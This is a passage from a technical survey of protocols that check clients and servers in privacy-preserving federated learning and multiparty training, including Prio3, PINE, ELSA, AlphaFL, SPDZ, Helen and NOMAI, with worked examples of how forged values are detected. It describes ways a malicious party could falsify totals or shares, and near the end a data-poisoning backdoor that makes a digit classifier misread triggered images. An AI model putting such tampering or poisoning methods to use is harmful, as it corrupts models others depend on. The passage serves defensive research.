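Removing a cheating client is much easier when two servers share the work. Each client splits its update into two random-looking vectors that add up to the real one, sends one to each server, and can then disconnect. Each server adds up the vectors it receives, and adding the two totals gives the sum of all updates. Because clients don't share masks that have to cancel, both servers can leave out the vectors of a client that cheats or drops out.

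A client can split its update between two servers without doubling the upload. It sends one server a short random seed, which that server expands into a vector, and sends the other server the update minus that vector.

The servers still have to find out which participants cheated. Neither server can tell from its own share whether the hidden number is 1 or 900, and if they combined their shares, both would learn the number.

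### A proof about one bit

In *Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017), the client proves to both servers at once that its value is valid. Suppose each phone reports a bit $x$, which is 1 if it has a certain app and 0 if not. A valid $x$ satisfies $x(x-1) = 0$. The servers can subtract 1 without communicating, because only one of them needs to subtract it from its share. But neither can multiply two hidden values alone, so the client does the multiplication and the servers test its answer at a random point.

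In a small example modulo 101, an honest client has $x = 1$. It draws a line $f$ that reaches $x$ at $t = 1$ and a line $g$ that reaches $x - 1$ at $t = 1$. Both lines start from random heights at $t = 0$, here 20 and 7. The client then multiplies them:

$$f(t) = 20 - 19t, \qquad g(t) = 7 - 7t, \qquad h(t) = f(t)\,g(t) = 39 + 30t + 32t^2.$$

At $t = 1$, $h$ equals $x(x-1)$, which must be 0. The client splits $x$, the two starting heights and the three coefficients of $h$ into shares and sends them to the servers. The servers use their test point, here 5, only after the client has sent the shares. Server 1 draws a line from its share of $f(0)$, which is 90, to its share of $x$, which is 38, and reads off the height at 5, which is its share of $f(5)$. It finds its share of $g(5)$ the same way.

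| Value | Server 1's share | Server 2's share | Sum modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 38 | 64 | 1 (stays hidden) |
| $f(0)$ | 90 | 31 | 20 (stays hidden) |
| $h(1)$ | 44 | 57 | 0 |
| $f(5)$ | 32 | 95 | 26 |
| $g(5)$ | 46 | 27 | 73 |
| $h(5)$ | 63 | 17 | 80 |

The servers reveal the last four sums to each other. The product $26 \times 73$ is 80 modulo 101, which matches $h(5)$, and $h(1)$ is 0, so they accept. The values 26 and 73 reveal nothing about $x$ because the lines started from random heights. A test at $t = 1$ would reveal $x$, so the servers never run the test at that point.

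Now suppose a client enters 50 to make the app look popular. The true product $50 \times 49$ is 26 modulo 101, so the correct $h$ would expose the false entry. The client has to send a false polynomial that is 0 at $t = 1$. But two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points. The client can guess that the test will be at 5 or 9 and make the false polynomial correct there, but it will fail at the other 98 permitted points. The client therefore passes the test 2% of the time.

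A rule with $M$ multiplications works the same way, with $f$ and $g$ passing through the inputs of all of them at $t = 1, \ldots, M$. In the original protocol, the servers keep $f$ and $g$ hidden even at the test point and multiply them with a triple of random numbers $a$, $b$ and $c = ab$, as in the hospital system described earlier. The client supplies this triple and could supply a false one, so the servers multiply the tested equation by $t$, which raises its degree by one. For a number system with $|\mathbb{F}|$ values, this gives

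$$\Pr[\text{a false proof passes}] \;\le\; \frac{2M+1}{|\mathbb{F}|}.$$

With $M = 1$ and 101 values, the limit is about 3%. Real systems use far more values. Checking every bit of an update with 262,144 16-bit entries takes about 4.2 million multiplications, and with $2^{128}$ values a false proof passes less than once in $10^{31}$ attempts. Extra computing power doesn't help, because the client can only guess the test point. The single-server proofs in RoFL and ACORN-detect, by contrast, depend on discrete logarithms being hard to compute.

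The servers also avoid most of the computation that conventional zero-knowledge proofs require. In tests with five servers around the world, Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh found that their system was 5.7 times slower than collecting the data with no privacy, while a system using conventional proofs was 267 times slower. For a survey of 434 true-or-false questions, a client needed 26 milliseconds and the servers under 2 milliseconds per client. The servers exchange the same small amount of data regardless of the submission's length, but the client's proof grows with the number of multiplications in the check.

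### Prio3 and the draft specification

*Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026) specifies Prio3, a revised version of this protocol, in enough detail for different organisations to build compatible software. Prio3 needs no triples, because the servers open the values at the test point, as in the example above.

For long lists of bits, Prio3 merges the checks into a single equation,

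$$r\,x_1(x_1-1) + r^2 x_2(x_2-1) + \cdots + r^N x_N(x_N-1) = 0,$$

where $r$ is random. If every entry is a bit, the sum is 0 for any $r$, and otherwise it is almost certainly not. To save a round of messages, the client derives $r$ from a hash of its own shares. This gives a dishonest client an opening, since it can split an invalid value in many different ways on its own computer until it finds an $r$ that makes the sum vanish. Barnes and colleagues therefore require a number system with about $2^{128}$ values for such checks, or at least three separate proofs with about $2^{64}$.

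Ranges whose size isn't a power of two need a different weight for the last bit. If a car may report speeds from 0 to 200, the client sends eight bits with the weights 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 73. The weights add up to 200, so no combination of bits can exceed the limit, and every permitted speed has at least one combination.

Prio3 comes in five variants, for counts, sums, sums of vectors, histograms and lists of yes-or-no answers. None of them enforces an L2 bound. The vector variant can limit each entry of a model update, but it sends every bit as a 16-byte number. Although it saves computation, it uploads about 67 MB for 262,144 entries of 16 bits, more than the 51 MB that RoFL needs with a single server.

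The specification is close to publication but not finished. Draft 22, dated 14 August 2026, comes from a cryptography group in the Internet Research Task Force, a sister organisation of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). It will be an informational document, not an Internet standard. The document history in the IETF's *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (2026) shows that the task force's steering group opened a ballot on 18 October and that three members had recorded "No Objection" by 29 October. It also lists two public implementations, one of them Cloudflare's.

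A companion draft, however, is intended to become a standard. The *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (DAP), by Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues (2026), describes how clients and two servers run Prio3 over ordinary web connections. Draft 20 appeared in October 2026, and the working group had reached consensus but had not yet completed the write-up.

Both drafts protect privacy much better than they protect the result when a server is malicious. As long as one server is honest, the other learns nothing about an individual value beyond what the total reveals, even if it colludes with dishonest clients and with whoever receives the result. But either server can falsify the total. If Server 2 adds 500 to its share before publishing it, the result is 500 too high and nobody can tell. Geoghegan and colleagues add that a server can leave out reports or interfere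 with the check on a single client. A server can also help a client cheat by revealing the secret key from which both servers derive their test points. A client that knows the test will be at 5 can easily write a false polynomial that has the correct value there.

The total can reveal a client's value if a server controls who contributes to it. A malicious server could fill a batch with 99 reports of its own and one honest report, then subtract its own 99 from the total. DAP lets the servers require a minimum number of reports, but the fake reports count towards that minimum, so operators also need to authenticate clients or add noise to the result.

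Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh accepted the risk of a false total because protecting against it would have weakened privacy and slowed the system. They argue that because there are only a few servers, run by known administrators, the others can expel a faulty one by ordinary means. That works only if somebody notices the fault, and a modest change to a total may look normal.

### Checking long updates

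An L2 bound is the more useful rule for federated learning. *PINE* (Rothblum, Omri and colleagues, 2023) enforces it exactly without sending every bit of every entry.

The client first proves that the sum of the squares, modulo $q$, is at most $B^2$. With a bound of 5 and a modulus of 101, the vector (10, 1) would again pass, because its sum of squares is 101, which is 0 modulo 101. RoFL's remedy, a limit on each entry, would again require processing all the bits of every entry, this time on secret-shared data.

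PINE tests for wraparound with the same random projections as ACORN-detect, which multiply each entry by −1, 0 or 1 (0 half the time) and add up the results. Each server can do this alone on its shares. The client then proves that the hidden total is small, in this example between −8 and 8. An honest vector such as (3, 4) never gives a total above 7 in absolute value. The vector (10, 1) gives at least 9 in absolute value unless the 10 is multiplied by 0, so it fails half the time. Rothblum and colleagues prove that with a large enough modulus, every vector that wraps around fails each test with probability at least one half.

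With long vectors, an honest client will occasionally fail a test too, and the servers would learn something about its update if they saw which one. So the client secretly marks a quarter of the tests to be skipped, including any it failed. The servers check that exactly three quarters remain, without seeing which. For $N$ tests, this limits a cheating client's chance of hiding a wraparound to

$$\Pr[\text{pass at least } \tfrac{3}{4}N \text{ tests}] \;\le\; e^{-N/8}.$$

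With 300 tests, this is about 5 in $10^{17}$. The client sends bits only for the totals of these tests and for the sum of squares, and the number of bits hardly depends on the length of the update.

The table compares the extra traffic with that of sending every bit, as Prio3 does. Rothblum and colleagues calculated it for 8-byte numbers and a chance of about 1 in $10^{15}$ that a false proof passes.

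| Entries in the update | Upload with no check | Added by PINE | Added by sending every bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80 kB | 22% | More than 1,500% |
| 100,000 | 0.8 MB | 3.2% | More than 1,500% |
| 1,000,000 | 8 MB | 0.5% | More than 1,500% |
| 10,000,000 | 80 MB | 0.13% | More than 1,500% |

PINE would need roughly 2.1 MB for an update of 262,144 entries, while ACORN-detect needs only 0.84 MB. For a million entries, PINE needs 8 MB and RiseFL, which also enforces the bound only approximately, needs 31 MB. These figures cover traffic, not computing time. The IETF's *References to draft-irtf-cfrg-vdaf* shows that PINE has its own draft specification, built on the same framework as Prio3. Like Prio3, PINE keeps updates private from one malicious server but relies on both servers to carry out the check honestly.

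Two servers can also compare different clients' hidden updates, which a client's proof about its own update cannot do. *FLiPD* (Chandran, Önen and Schneider, 2026) has the servers count the bits in which each pair of updates differs, then drop every client whose total lies more than two standard deviations from the mean. Comparing bits requires little work in this setting, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of clients. If the totals follow a normal distribution, the filter drops about 4.5% of clients even when nobody attacks. The protocol also assumes that both servers are semi-honest.

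### When one of the servers cheats

Three protocols go further than PINE in computing the check between the servers, but they guarantee different things if a server is malicious.

*ELSA* (Rathee, Shen and colleagues, 2023) builds on Prio+, an earlier two-server system in which clients share the individual bits of each entry. The number of bits limits the entry's size, so a three-bit entry cannot exceed 7. The servers convert the bits into ordinary shares and compute the sum of squares. The conversion needs random material, which the servers in Prio+ have to generate together, and this takes a lot of work. ELSA has each client generate it instead, and the servers check that it is correct. Clients therefore upload more, but those with slow connections can opt out.

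Because the client also supplies the random numbers the servers use on its update, it can predict every message they should exchange about the update, and it sends them a short fingerprint of these messages. If one server deviates to learn something about the update, the honest server detects a mismatch with the fingerprint. This protection adds 7% to 25% to the runtime. It doesn't cover the final addition, so a malicious server can still change the total. A malicious server can also let oversized updates from its accomplices pass the norm check. It could try to exclude everyone except one honest client, so the honest server releases nothing unless a minimum number of updates went into the total.

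Rathee and colleagues report that ELSA is 6 to 8 times faster than Prio and 146 to 305 times faster than RoFL. The RoFL comparison probably overstates ELSA's advantage over single-server protocols in general, since ACORN-detect, another single-server protocol, also has a far faster server than RoFL.

*AlphaFL* (Jiang, Zarezadeh et al., 2025) also detects a false total. It attaches an authentication code to every share. A server that alters a value cannot produce the matching code, so the honest server aborts. This covers both the norm check and the addition. AlphaFL takes 25% to 79% more time than ELSA but uses less communication.

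That figure applies only if no server colludes with a client. In this version, each client learns the whole key behind the codes because it has to help create the codes for its own update. A client that passed the key to a server would let that server forge codes. Jiang and colleagues offer a separate, more complicated version that tolerates such collusion.

AlphaFL also computes the norm bound from the clients' hidden updates and never reveals the bound or which clients failed the check. Jiang and colleagues hide the bound to keep attackers from adapting to it. Hiding it may matter less than it seems, since the bounds Lycklama and colleagues tested stopped single-round backdoors even when the attacker knew them. A drawback of hiding who failed is that the servers can't ban a client that fails in every round.

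Under AlphaFL, a malicious server can still stop training by aborting each time. *Mario* describes a protocol that works with any number of servers and delivers a correct result even when some servers and clients are malicious. This presumably requires an honest majority, as robustness generally does, and so more than two servers. *Mario* reports running 3.4 times faster than ELSA and 283 times faster than Prio+.

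| Protocol | Honest clients' updates if one server cheats | The result if one server cheats | Reported runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prio3 and PINE | Private | Can be wrong without anyone noticing | Not compared with ELSA |
| ELSA | Private | Can be wrong without anyone noticing | 7–25% above its own version for semi-honest servers |
| AlphaFL | Private | Correct, or the round stops | 25–79% above ELSA, without collusion between servers and clients |
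| Mario | Private | Correct | 3.4 times faster than ELSA |

Each protocol's own designers measured these times, so the differences between rows are only a rough guide. They do suggest that checking the servers' work adds an acceptable amount of runtime. Choosing ELSA over AlphaFL saves less than half of the runtime and gives up any assurance that the total is right.

### Will the servers stay apart?

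If both servers in any of the two-server protocols pool their shares, they can read every update without leaving a trace in the protocol's messages. Lycklama and colleagues object that companies have struggled to arrange independent servers. The second organisation has to run a reliable service and process data from every client, perhaps for a model it has no use for.

Rathee and colleagues answer that organisations already do this, citing telemetry in the Firefox browser, analytics for COVID-19 exposure notifications on phones, and systems for private web lookups and cryptocurrency wallets. These examples show that companies can find a second operator. But the browser and phone systems collect statistics such as histograms, which are tiny compared with an update of a million parameters. They are weaker evidence that someone would take on the same role for federated learning, where this heavier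 traffic repeats every round.

A second operator may not stay independent. Chandran and colleagues argue that separate organisations have legal, contractual and reputational reasons not to collude. This is plausible for two well-known institutions that would both suffer from a scandal, but less so for a company and a contractor that depends on its business. Contracts also do little to prevent accidents. Geoghegan and colleagues warn that if both operators store unencrypted shares with the same cloud provider, that provider can recombine them.

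An outsider may be able to recover the shares without help from any server. Clients encrypt each share before sending it, but DAP's default encryption relies on discrete logarithms, so a future quantum computer could decrypt recorded messages. RoFL's commitments face the same long-term risk.

Single-server protocols also require trust, since *Armadillo* and ACORN-robust protect updates only from a semi-honest server. ELSA and AlphaFL protect them even if one server is malicious, provided the other doesn't collude with it. For a phone company with a credible partner, I expect the two-server assumption to be easier to defend, because it doesn't require users to trust the company's own server.

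Adding servers makes collusion harder. Prio3 works with any number of servers and keeps the data private as long as one of them is honest. But each additional server can also falsify the total, so adding servers strengthens privacy while making correctness harder to ensure.

If five hospitals each ran one of five Prio3 servers, no hospital would have to trust another with its shares. Stanislav Smyshlyaev, who is guiding the specification through review, described a weakness of this arrangement in the IETF record. If the servers are also the only clients, four colluding hospitals can subtract their own updates from the sum and read the fifth's, as they could with any protocol that reveals an exact sum. The more immediate problem is that a malicious hospital would also run a server, and could change the total without getting caught. It would be better for two of the hospitals to run AlphaFL.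 They would need the version that tolerates collusion, because a hospital that runs a server also submits updates as a client. The 25% to 79% figure doesn't include that version's overhead.

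## Checking each step when the whole training runs on hidden data

ELSA and AlphaFL check updates that clients have computed on their own machines. If a few servers instead run the entire training on secret-shared data, clients contribute only data, so they have no update to craft. But the servers must perform millions of multiplications on numbers that none of them can read, and a malicious server can tamper with any of these multiplications.

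### How one wrong message changes a product

In the earlier multiplication of $x = 7$ and $y = 4$, with the triple $a = 5$, $b = 9$ and $c = 45$, the servers reveal $d = x - a = 2$ and $e = y - b = -5$ and compute shares of $c + db + ea + de = 28$.

To reveal $d$, each server announces its share of it. If one server announces a share that is 1 too high, everyone continues with $d = 3$ and gets $45 + 27 - 25 - 15 = 32$. An error of $\delta$ in $d$ changes the product by

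$$\delta b + \delta e = \delta y,$$

so the servers have in effect multiplied $x + \delta$ by $y$, here 8 by 4. The honest servers notice nothing, because $d$ looks random whether it is right or wrong, and all later steps run normally on the false product.

A server has more control if it adds a number directly to its share of a stored value. The structure of the network is public, so the server knows which share belongs to the parameter that raises the score for "healthy". If it adds a large number to that share at the end of training, the finished model will classify more patients as healthy, even though every hospital supplied correct records.

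### A code for every hidden value

SPDZ, a family of protocols dating from 2012, attaches an authentication code to every hidden value. The code for $x$ is $\alpha x$, where $\alpha$ is a secret key. The servers hold shares of the key, each value and each code, but no server knows the key. In this example, the key is 17 and the value is the product 28, so the code is $17 \times 28 \equiv 72 \pmod{101}$.

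| | Server 1's share | Server 2's share | Sum modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 60 | 58 | 17 |
| Value | 90 | 39 | 28 |
| Code | 15 | 57 | 72 |

Suppose the servers reveal the value and Server 2 announces 44 instead of 39, so the value appears to be 33. To check it, each server multiplies 33 by its share of the key and subtracts its share of the code, working modulo 101. Server 1 gets $60 \times 33 - 15$, which is 46, and Server 2 gets $58 \times 33 - 57$, which is 39. These add up to 85. With the true value, the two results would have been 49 and 52, which add up to 0 modulo 101.

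Server 2 could lie about its result as well. It would have to lower it by 85, which is the key times its error of 5, and it doesn't know the key. It also can't wait to see Server 1's 46 and answer with 55, because both servers commit to their results before opening them. In general, a change of $e$ in a value passes only if the cheater also shifts its result by $\alpha e$. Any given shift is right for exactly one key, so

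$$\Pr[\text{a changed value passes}] = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{F}|}.$$

This is 1 in 101 here and about 3 in $10^{39}$ with a 128-bit prime.

The codes also remain valid during computation. If each of the two servers adds its code shares for $x$ and $y$, they get shares of $\alpha(x + y)$, the correct code for the sum. In a multiplication, the three numbers of the triple have codes too, so a false $d$ fails the check. The product is a sum of coded values with public multipliers, so it gets a valid code without further messages. To save time, the servers test one random combination of many revealed numbers rather than each number separately.

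A hospital's data need codes from the start. The servers take a random number, say 60, that already has a code and reveal the number only to the hospital. To enter a 7, the hospital publishes $7 - 60$, which is 48 modulo 101, and the servers add 48 to the hidden 60. The code shows only that nobody has changed the value since the hospital entered it, so an invented measurement also gets a valid code.

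A valid code doesn't guarantee that a triple is correct, either. If $c$ is 46 when it should be 45, its code can still be valid, and every product that uses the triple will be wrong. The hospital system of Magara and colleagues has a semi-honest helper to deal out triples. Two servers that don't trust each other have no such helper, so they have to create the triples together before training begins, usually with homomorphic encryption, and then test the triples against one another.

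### Cheaper checks when most servers are honest

With three servers, at most one of which is malicious, copies can replace codes for much of the checking. The servers use replicated sharing, which *Federated Generation of Synthetic RNA-seq Data* describes in detail. The data owner splits each value into three random-looking pieces and gives each server two of them. For example, 28 could be split into 40, 55 and 34, which add up to 28 modulo 101. Server 1 holds 40 and 55, Server 2 holds 55 and 34, and Server 3 holds 34 and 40. To learn the value, Server 1 needs only the 34, which both other servers send. If Server 2 sends 39 instead, the two copies don't match.

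This check isn't enough for multiplication. Suppose the pieces of $x = 7$ are 50, 40 and 18, and those of $y = 4$ are 30, 60 and 15. The product is the sum of nine smaller products, such as $50 \times 30$. Each server can compute three of them from the pieces it holds, and the servers' totals are 44, 40 and 45, which add up to 28. Each server also hides its total by adding a random number, and these cancel in the sum. Each server then sends its total to one neighbour, so that two servers hold each piece of the new value. If Server 1 uses 49 instead of 44, the product becomes 33, but the check misses the error because both copies of the false piece match.

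The servers can catch this by testing many multiplications together. Suppose they have computed $7 \times 4$, $3 \times 5$ and $2 \times 6$, and a cheater has changed the second product from 15 to 20. The servers draw a random number $r$, say 10, only after this, and weight the products by $r$, $r^2$ and $r^3$, which are 10, 100 and 91 modulo 101. The weighted sum of the claimed products is 39, but the correct sum is 44. As in Prio3's merged check, errors rarely cancel under random weights. Errors in $m$ products cancel for at most $m$ values of $r$, so if $r$ can take $2^{128}$ values, the chance of this is negligible even for a billion products.

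The servers have to compute the correct sum from the hidden inputs, using less communication than repeating every multiplication would take. Damie and colleagues explain that an honest majority can multiply two hidden lists entry by entry and add up the results with a fixed amount of communication, however long the lists are. The cheater could falsify this calculation too, so the servers test it much as Prio's servers test a client's proof. They draw lines through the two halves of each list and keep the values at a random point, which leaves lists half as long. After 20 halvings, a million multiplications are reduced to one, which the servers compare with a random multiplication. The communication for the check therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of multiplications, though each server still has to process every entry.

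These probabilities depend on a prime modulus, while ordinary processors calculate most easily modulo a power of two. Modulo $2^{64}$, an error of $2^{63}$ disappears whenever the random weight is even, so a test would miss it half the time. Protocols that use such a modulus compensate by using longer numbers during the checks, which adds overhead.

### Stopping the run or finishing it

When the two copies, 39 and 34, differ, Server 1 can detect that one of the other servers sent a false value but not which one, so it has to abort. With four servers, the other three would all hold any piece that one server lacks. If one of those three sent a false value, the other two could outvote it, and training could continue. Many fast protocols that assume an honest majority still only abort, because that takes less work.

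SPDZ tolerates any number of malicious servers as long as one is honest, but it too offers only security with abort. A malicious server can end a week of training with one false share. It may receive the finished model first and then withhold the messages the others need to get it. An abort can also leak information about the hidden data.

*Robust and Verifiable MPC with Applications to Linear Machine Learning Inference* (Wang, Dani and colleagues, 2025) gets around the limit by adding a semi-honest third party. Each server's shares come with commitments that the others can update as the computation proceeds, so a false share exposes its sender. The third party then releases a key that lets the others decrypt a backup of the accused server's share, and the computation continues without a restart. With five servers, this works even if three are malicious. However, all participants must trust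 the third party to follow the protocol, and competing organisations may not agree on one. The tests also covered only the use of finished models, which takes far less computation than training.

### How much slower malicious security is

The MP-SPDZ software library runs the same program under many protocols, which allows fairly direct comparisons between them. *Secure Quantized Training for Deep Learning* (Keller and Sun, 2022) used it to measure the traffic of one exponentiation, a step that helps turn a classifier's scores into probabilities. The RNA-seq project used it for three servers that sort gene measurements, count them and add noise. *NOMAI* (Sun, Sadia and Roy Chowdhury, 2026) reports figures for Falcon, an earlier three-server system that trains neural networks. The Falcon rows show one training iteration with data from 1,000 users.

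| Computation | Servers | Time, semi-honest | Time, malicious | Traffic, semi-honest | Traffic, malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene statistics, 1,089 patients, about 980 genes | 3 | 117 s | 4,800 s | Not reported | Not reported |
| Gene statistics, 4,323 patients, about 980 genes | 3 | 427 s | 20,792 s | Not reported | Not reported |
| Falcon, handwritten digits, 500 parameters | 3 | 88 s | 144 s | 0.39 GB | 2.2 GB |
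| Falcon, CIFAR-10, 1.07 million parameters | 3 | 53 h | 86 h | 842 GB | 4,630 GB |
| One exponentiation | 3 | Not reported | Not reported | 2 kB | 40 kB |
| One exponentiation | 2 | Not reported | Not reported | 102 kB | 15.2 MB |

Malicious security made the gene statistics 41 to 49 times slower in these two cases, but Falcon only 1.6 times slower.

Neither ratio is a firm guide for training. In the gene project, the servers reveal the noisy counts and one of them fits the model in the clear, so no training happens on hidden data. All three servers also ran on one machine, so the times leave out network delays. The Falcon figures are less reliable than they look, because the ratios are the same for every network and every number of users. Sun and colleagues probably scaled them from a few measurements instead of timing each case.

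*MPC-enabled Privacy-Preserving Neural Network Training against Malicious Attack* (2020) reports that training neural networks with SPDZ-type codes has an overhead of around a factor of two compared with SecureNN, a three-server system whose results a malicious server can falsify. This factor doesn't isolate the overhead of the codes, because the newer system also needs one round of messages instead of eight for a step that helps compute the network's gradients.

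### Where the extra cost comes from

Addition requires no messages even with codes, and matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a neural network's computation, is also fairly efficient. Multiplying a 100 by 1,000 matrix by a 1,000 by 10 matrix involves a million multiplications, each with its own messages if done separately. Damie and colleagues describe ready-made triples for whole matrices, which let servers with a dishonest majority exchange data in proportion to the combined size of the inputs and output, 111,000 numbers in this example. With an honest majority, the traffic is proportional to the output alone, which has 1,000 numbers. Both methods have versions for malicious servers.

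Most of the remaining overhead comes from operations on the individual bits of a hidden number. According to Keller and Sun, a comparison takes about ten times the resources of multiplying two whole numbers, and a division or an exponentiation takes about a hundred times. Multiplying two fractions also takes about ten times the resources. The servers store a fraction as a scaled whole number, such as $0.5 \times 2^{16}$ for 0.5. Multiplying two such numbers doubles the number of binary places, so the servers have to remove the extra places from a value they cannot see.

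For these operations, the servers use random numbers that they hold both as whole numbers and as separate bits. A malicious server could make the two versions disagree, so the servers have to produce extra random numbers and test them. For exponentiation, malicious security multiplied the traffic by 20 with three servers and by 150 with two. Training doesn't necessarily slow down by the same factor, because a classifier needs exponentiation only at its last step. The gene project, by contrast, sorts every gene's measurements and compares each one with three thresholds, which probably explains much of its large ratio.

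An honest majority greatly reduces communication. In the same measurements, three servers protected against one malicious member exchanged 40 kB per exponentiation, less than half of what two semi-honest servers exchanged. Full training runs are also faster with an honest majority. Keller and Sun trained a digit classifier to 99.2% accuracy in 3.5 hours, within 0.2 percentage points of the same network trained on visible data. With a two-party protocol based on homomorphic encryption, they needed almost five days to reach 98.6%. A defender who can find a third independent operator should therefore do so before trying to cut back on checks.

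Graphics processors greatly speed up ordinary training, but they help much less here because the servers spend so much time exchanging data. Keller and Sun's system ran on ordinary processors and was 40% faster than a competing system that gave each party a graphics processor.

### Competitors that trust only themselves

Some organisations can't rely on an honest majority. Two large North American banks wanted to train a model to detect money laundering across both banks, but told Zheng, Popa and colleagues (2019) that they weren't comfortable trusting competitors with sensitive data. The researchers therefore designed *Helen*, an early system for competing organisations in which all participants but one may be malicious. It trains only linear models, which predict a result from a weighted sum of the inputs and are common in medicine and finance.

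Helen avoids most of the hidden computation by having each party summarise its own data first. To fit a line through the origin with one input $x$ and a result $y$, a party needs only two totals, the sum of $x^2$ and the sum of $xy$. For example, the records (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 7) give totals of 14 and 31, so the best slope is $31/14$, or about 2.2. A million records would also reduce to two totals. With 90 inputs, the summary is mainly a 90-by-90 table of numbers, however many records the party has.

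Training then proceeds as follows:

1. Each party encrypts its summary, sends it to the others and proves that it knows the contents. From then on, it cannot switch to different data.
2. In each iteration, each party uses its summary to improve the shared model, which it sees only in encrypted form, and proves in zero knowledge that it calculated correctly.
3. The parties combine their results with SPDZ and start the next iteration. A few tens of iterations are enough.
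4. All parties together decrypt the finished model. If even one refuses, nobody can decrypt it.

The summary contains an inverse matrix, which is difficult to compute on hidden data but easy to check. To show that 0.25 is the inverse of 4, a party only has to prove that $0.25 \times 4 = 1$. Helen checks matrices the same way. Because rounding makes the product slightly different from 1, the party also proves that the difference is small.

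Helen took under three hours to train a model on data from four parties, each with 100,000 records of 90 inputs. Zheng and colleagues estimate that standard training under SPDZ would take three months. Much of the speedup comes from training on summaries of the records instead of processing the records repeatedly. Neural network training has no comparably short summary to work from, so it doesn't get this speedup.

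Helen also shares the weaknesses of other protocols that allow a dishonest majority. A party can stop training at any time or keep the others from getting the model at the end. Zheng and colleagues suggest legal action against parties that do this, since the others can easily detect it. That is reasonable when the parties are banks bound by contracts, but not when they are anonymous phone users.

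### Committees that train on hidden weights

NOMAI, the 2026 system by Sun and colleagues, is meant for phones. It also hides the model from users, because a company may consider the parameters a trade secret. The company's server splits the parameters into shares and sends them to many committees of users. Each user's data go to one committee, whose members jointly compute the gradients, the directions in which the data would move the model. The committees then add up their results, and only the server learns the total.

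The sharing method packs ten or more values into one share, so one multiplication of shares multiplies all of them. The committees must be large enough that any of them is very unlikely to get too many corrupt users by chance. With 100,000 users, 1% of them corrupt, the malicious version of the digit classifier uses 1,860 committees of 53 members. Each committee can tolerate 13 corrupt members, and the risk that any committee has more is at most 1 in $10^{12}$.

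The next table shows the resources each committee member needs for one iteration with 100,000 users. The figures before the arrows are for semi-honest security and those after them for malicious security. The last column assumes a slow connection on which a message and its reply take 100 milliseconds.

| Data and size of network | Computing time | Traffic | Message rounds | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
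| Breast-cancer records, 1,600 parameters | 3 → 77 ms | 1.3 → 22 MB | 14 → 33 | 1.4 → 3.4 s |
| Handwritten digits, 500 parameters | 283 → 462 ms | 29 → 47 MB | 36 → 53 | 3.9 → 5.8 s |
| CIFAR-10, 1.07 million parameters | 1.7 → 2.6 s | 70 → 253 MB | 38 → 67 | 5.5 → 9.3 s |

Computing time increases by far the most for the smallest computation, by a factor of 23, because the checks take much longer than the training itself. But on a slow connection the members mostly wait for messages, so the total time grows only by a factor of 2.4.

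These increases are so small partly because NOMAI doesn't check the training. The committees compute gradients with a semi-honest protocol and then check each gradient against a norm bound. Sun and colleagues argue that the server has to enforce such a bound anyway, since users can submit bad data. If a committee member tampers with the computation, either the gradient exceeds the bound and the committee rejects it, or the result is a gradient that the server would have accepted from its owner. The server also keeps the bound secret and stops if committees reject more gradients than the expected number of corrupt users would explain.

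This may weaken malicious security more than Sun and colleagues suggest when they call it a slight relaxation. A norm bound normally limits what attackers can do with their own updates. Here, a corrupt member can also alter the gradients of honest users in its committee. If 1% of users are corrupt, about 41% of 53-member committees contain at least one corrupt member. A small minority could then push a large share of all gradients in the same direction. The attackers could not see the gradients they were altering, but small changes would often stay within the bound and cause no unusual number of rejections.

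The server could also cheat by giving one committee a different model from the others, chosen so that the total reveals a particular user's data. The committees therefore compare their hidden copies before they start, and abort if the copies differ.

The models are also weak by current standards. The digit classifier reached 92.0% accuracy and the CIFAR-10 network 52.0%. The digit classifier has only about 500 parameters, and NOMAI replaces some standard neural network steps with polynomials, which are easier to compute on shares. With a million users, a committee member training the CIFAR-10 network would exchange 472 MB per iteration under malicious security, which is a lot for a phone.

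### Why encryption alone doesn't show what the server computed

With homomorphic encryption, a single server can train on data it cannot read, but the encryption does not force it to run the agreed computation. Anyone with the public key can encrypt, so a server that should add an encrypted 4 to an encrypted 7 can instead return a fresh encryption of 50, and the owner of the secret key will decrypt it without any error. The server can also compute the true sum and add an encrypted 5 to it. A scheme cannot simply rule out such changes, because the encryption is useful precisely because it allows computation on encrypted values.

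In a verifiable version, the server has to attach a proof of its computation. Helen needs such proofs because each party multiplies its own matrix $X$ by an encrypted matrix $Y$ and returns the encrypted product $Z$. For two matrices of 90 by 90 numbers, proving every individual multiplication would take 729,000 proofs. Instead, the verifier picks a random number $t$ and forms the vector $\mathbf{t} = (t, t^2, t^3, \ldots)$, and the party proves only that

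$$\mathbf{t}Z = (\mathbf{t}X)\,Y.$$

For example, take

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Y = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Z = \begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 \\ 43 & 50 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With $t = 10$, both sides equal (4490, 5220). If the party changes the 50 in $Z$ to 51, the left side becomes (4490, 5320). For 90 by 90 matrices, this test requires proofs for 8,100 multiplications, a ninetieth of the original number.

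The method is efficient because the party knows $X$ and only $Y$ is encrypted. A server that trains a neural network entirely on encrypted data knows neither $X$ nor $Y$, and has to prove every operation on ciphertexts, which are much larger than the numbers they encrypt. Training on encrypted data is very slow even without these proofs. Keller and Sun cite an earlier project that needed eight days to train a digit classifier under homomorphic encryption alone. Sun and colleagues give 86 hours as the time for a single iteration of their CIFAR-10 network under Poseidon, a system that uses homomorphic encryption and assumes semi-honest participants.

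## Testing the data that enter an encrypted computation

Even a proof of every operation would show only that the servers trained correctly on the data they received. In *SafeNet*, Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea (2022) measured the effect of a single dishonest data owner. Twenty owners secret-shared images of handwritten 1s and 7s, and the servers trained a classifier on all of them. One owner added 100 images of 1s with a white pixel in the top left corner and labelled them as 7s. The model classified all 100 of the attacker's target images as 7s, while its accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 99%. The results were similar under four MPC settings, including two secure against a malicious server, because every server had followed the protocol.

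### Fixing the data in advance

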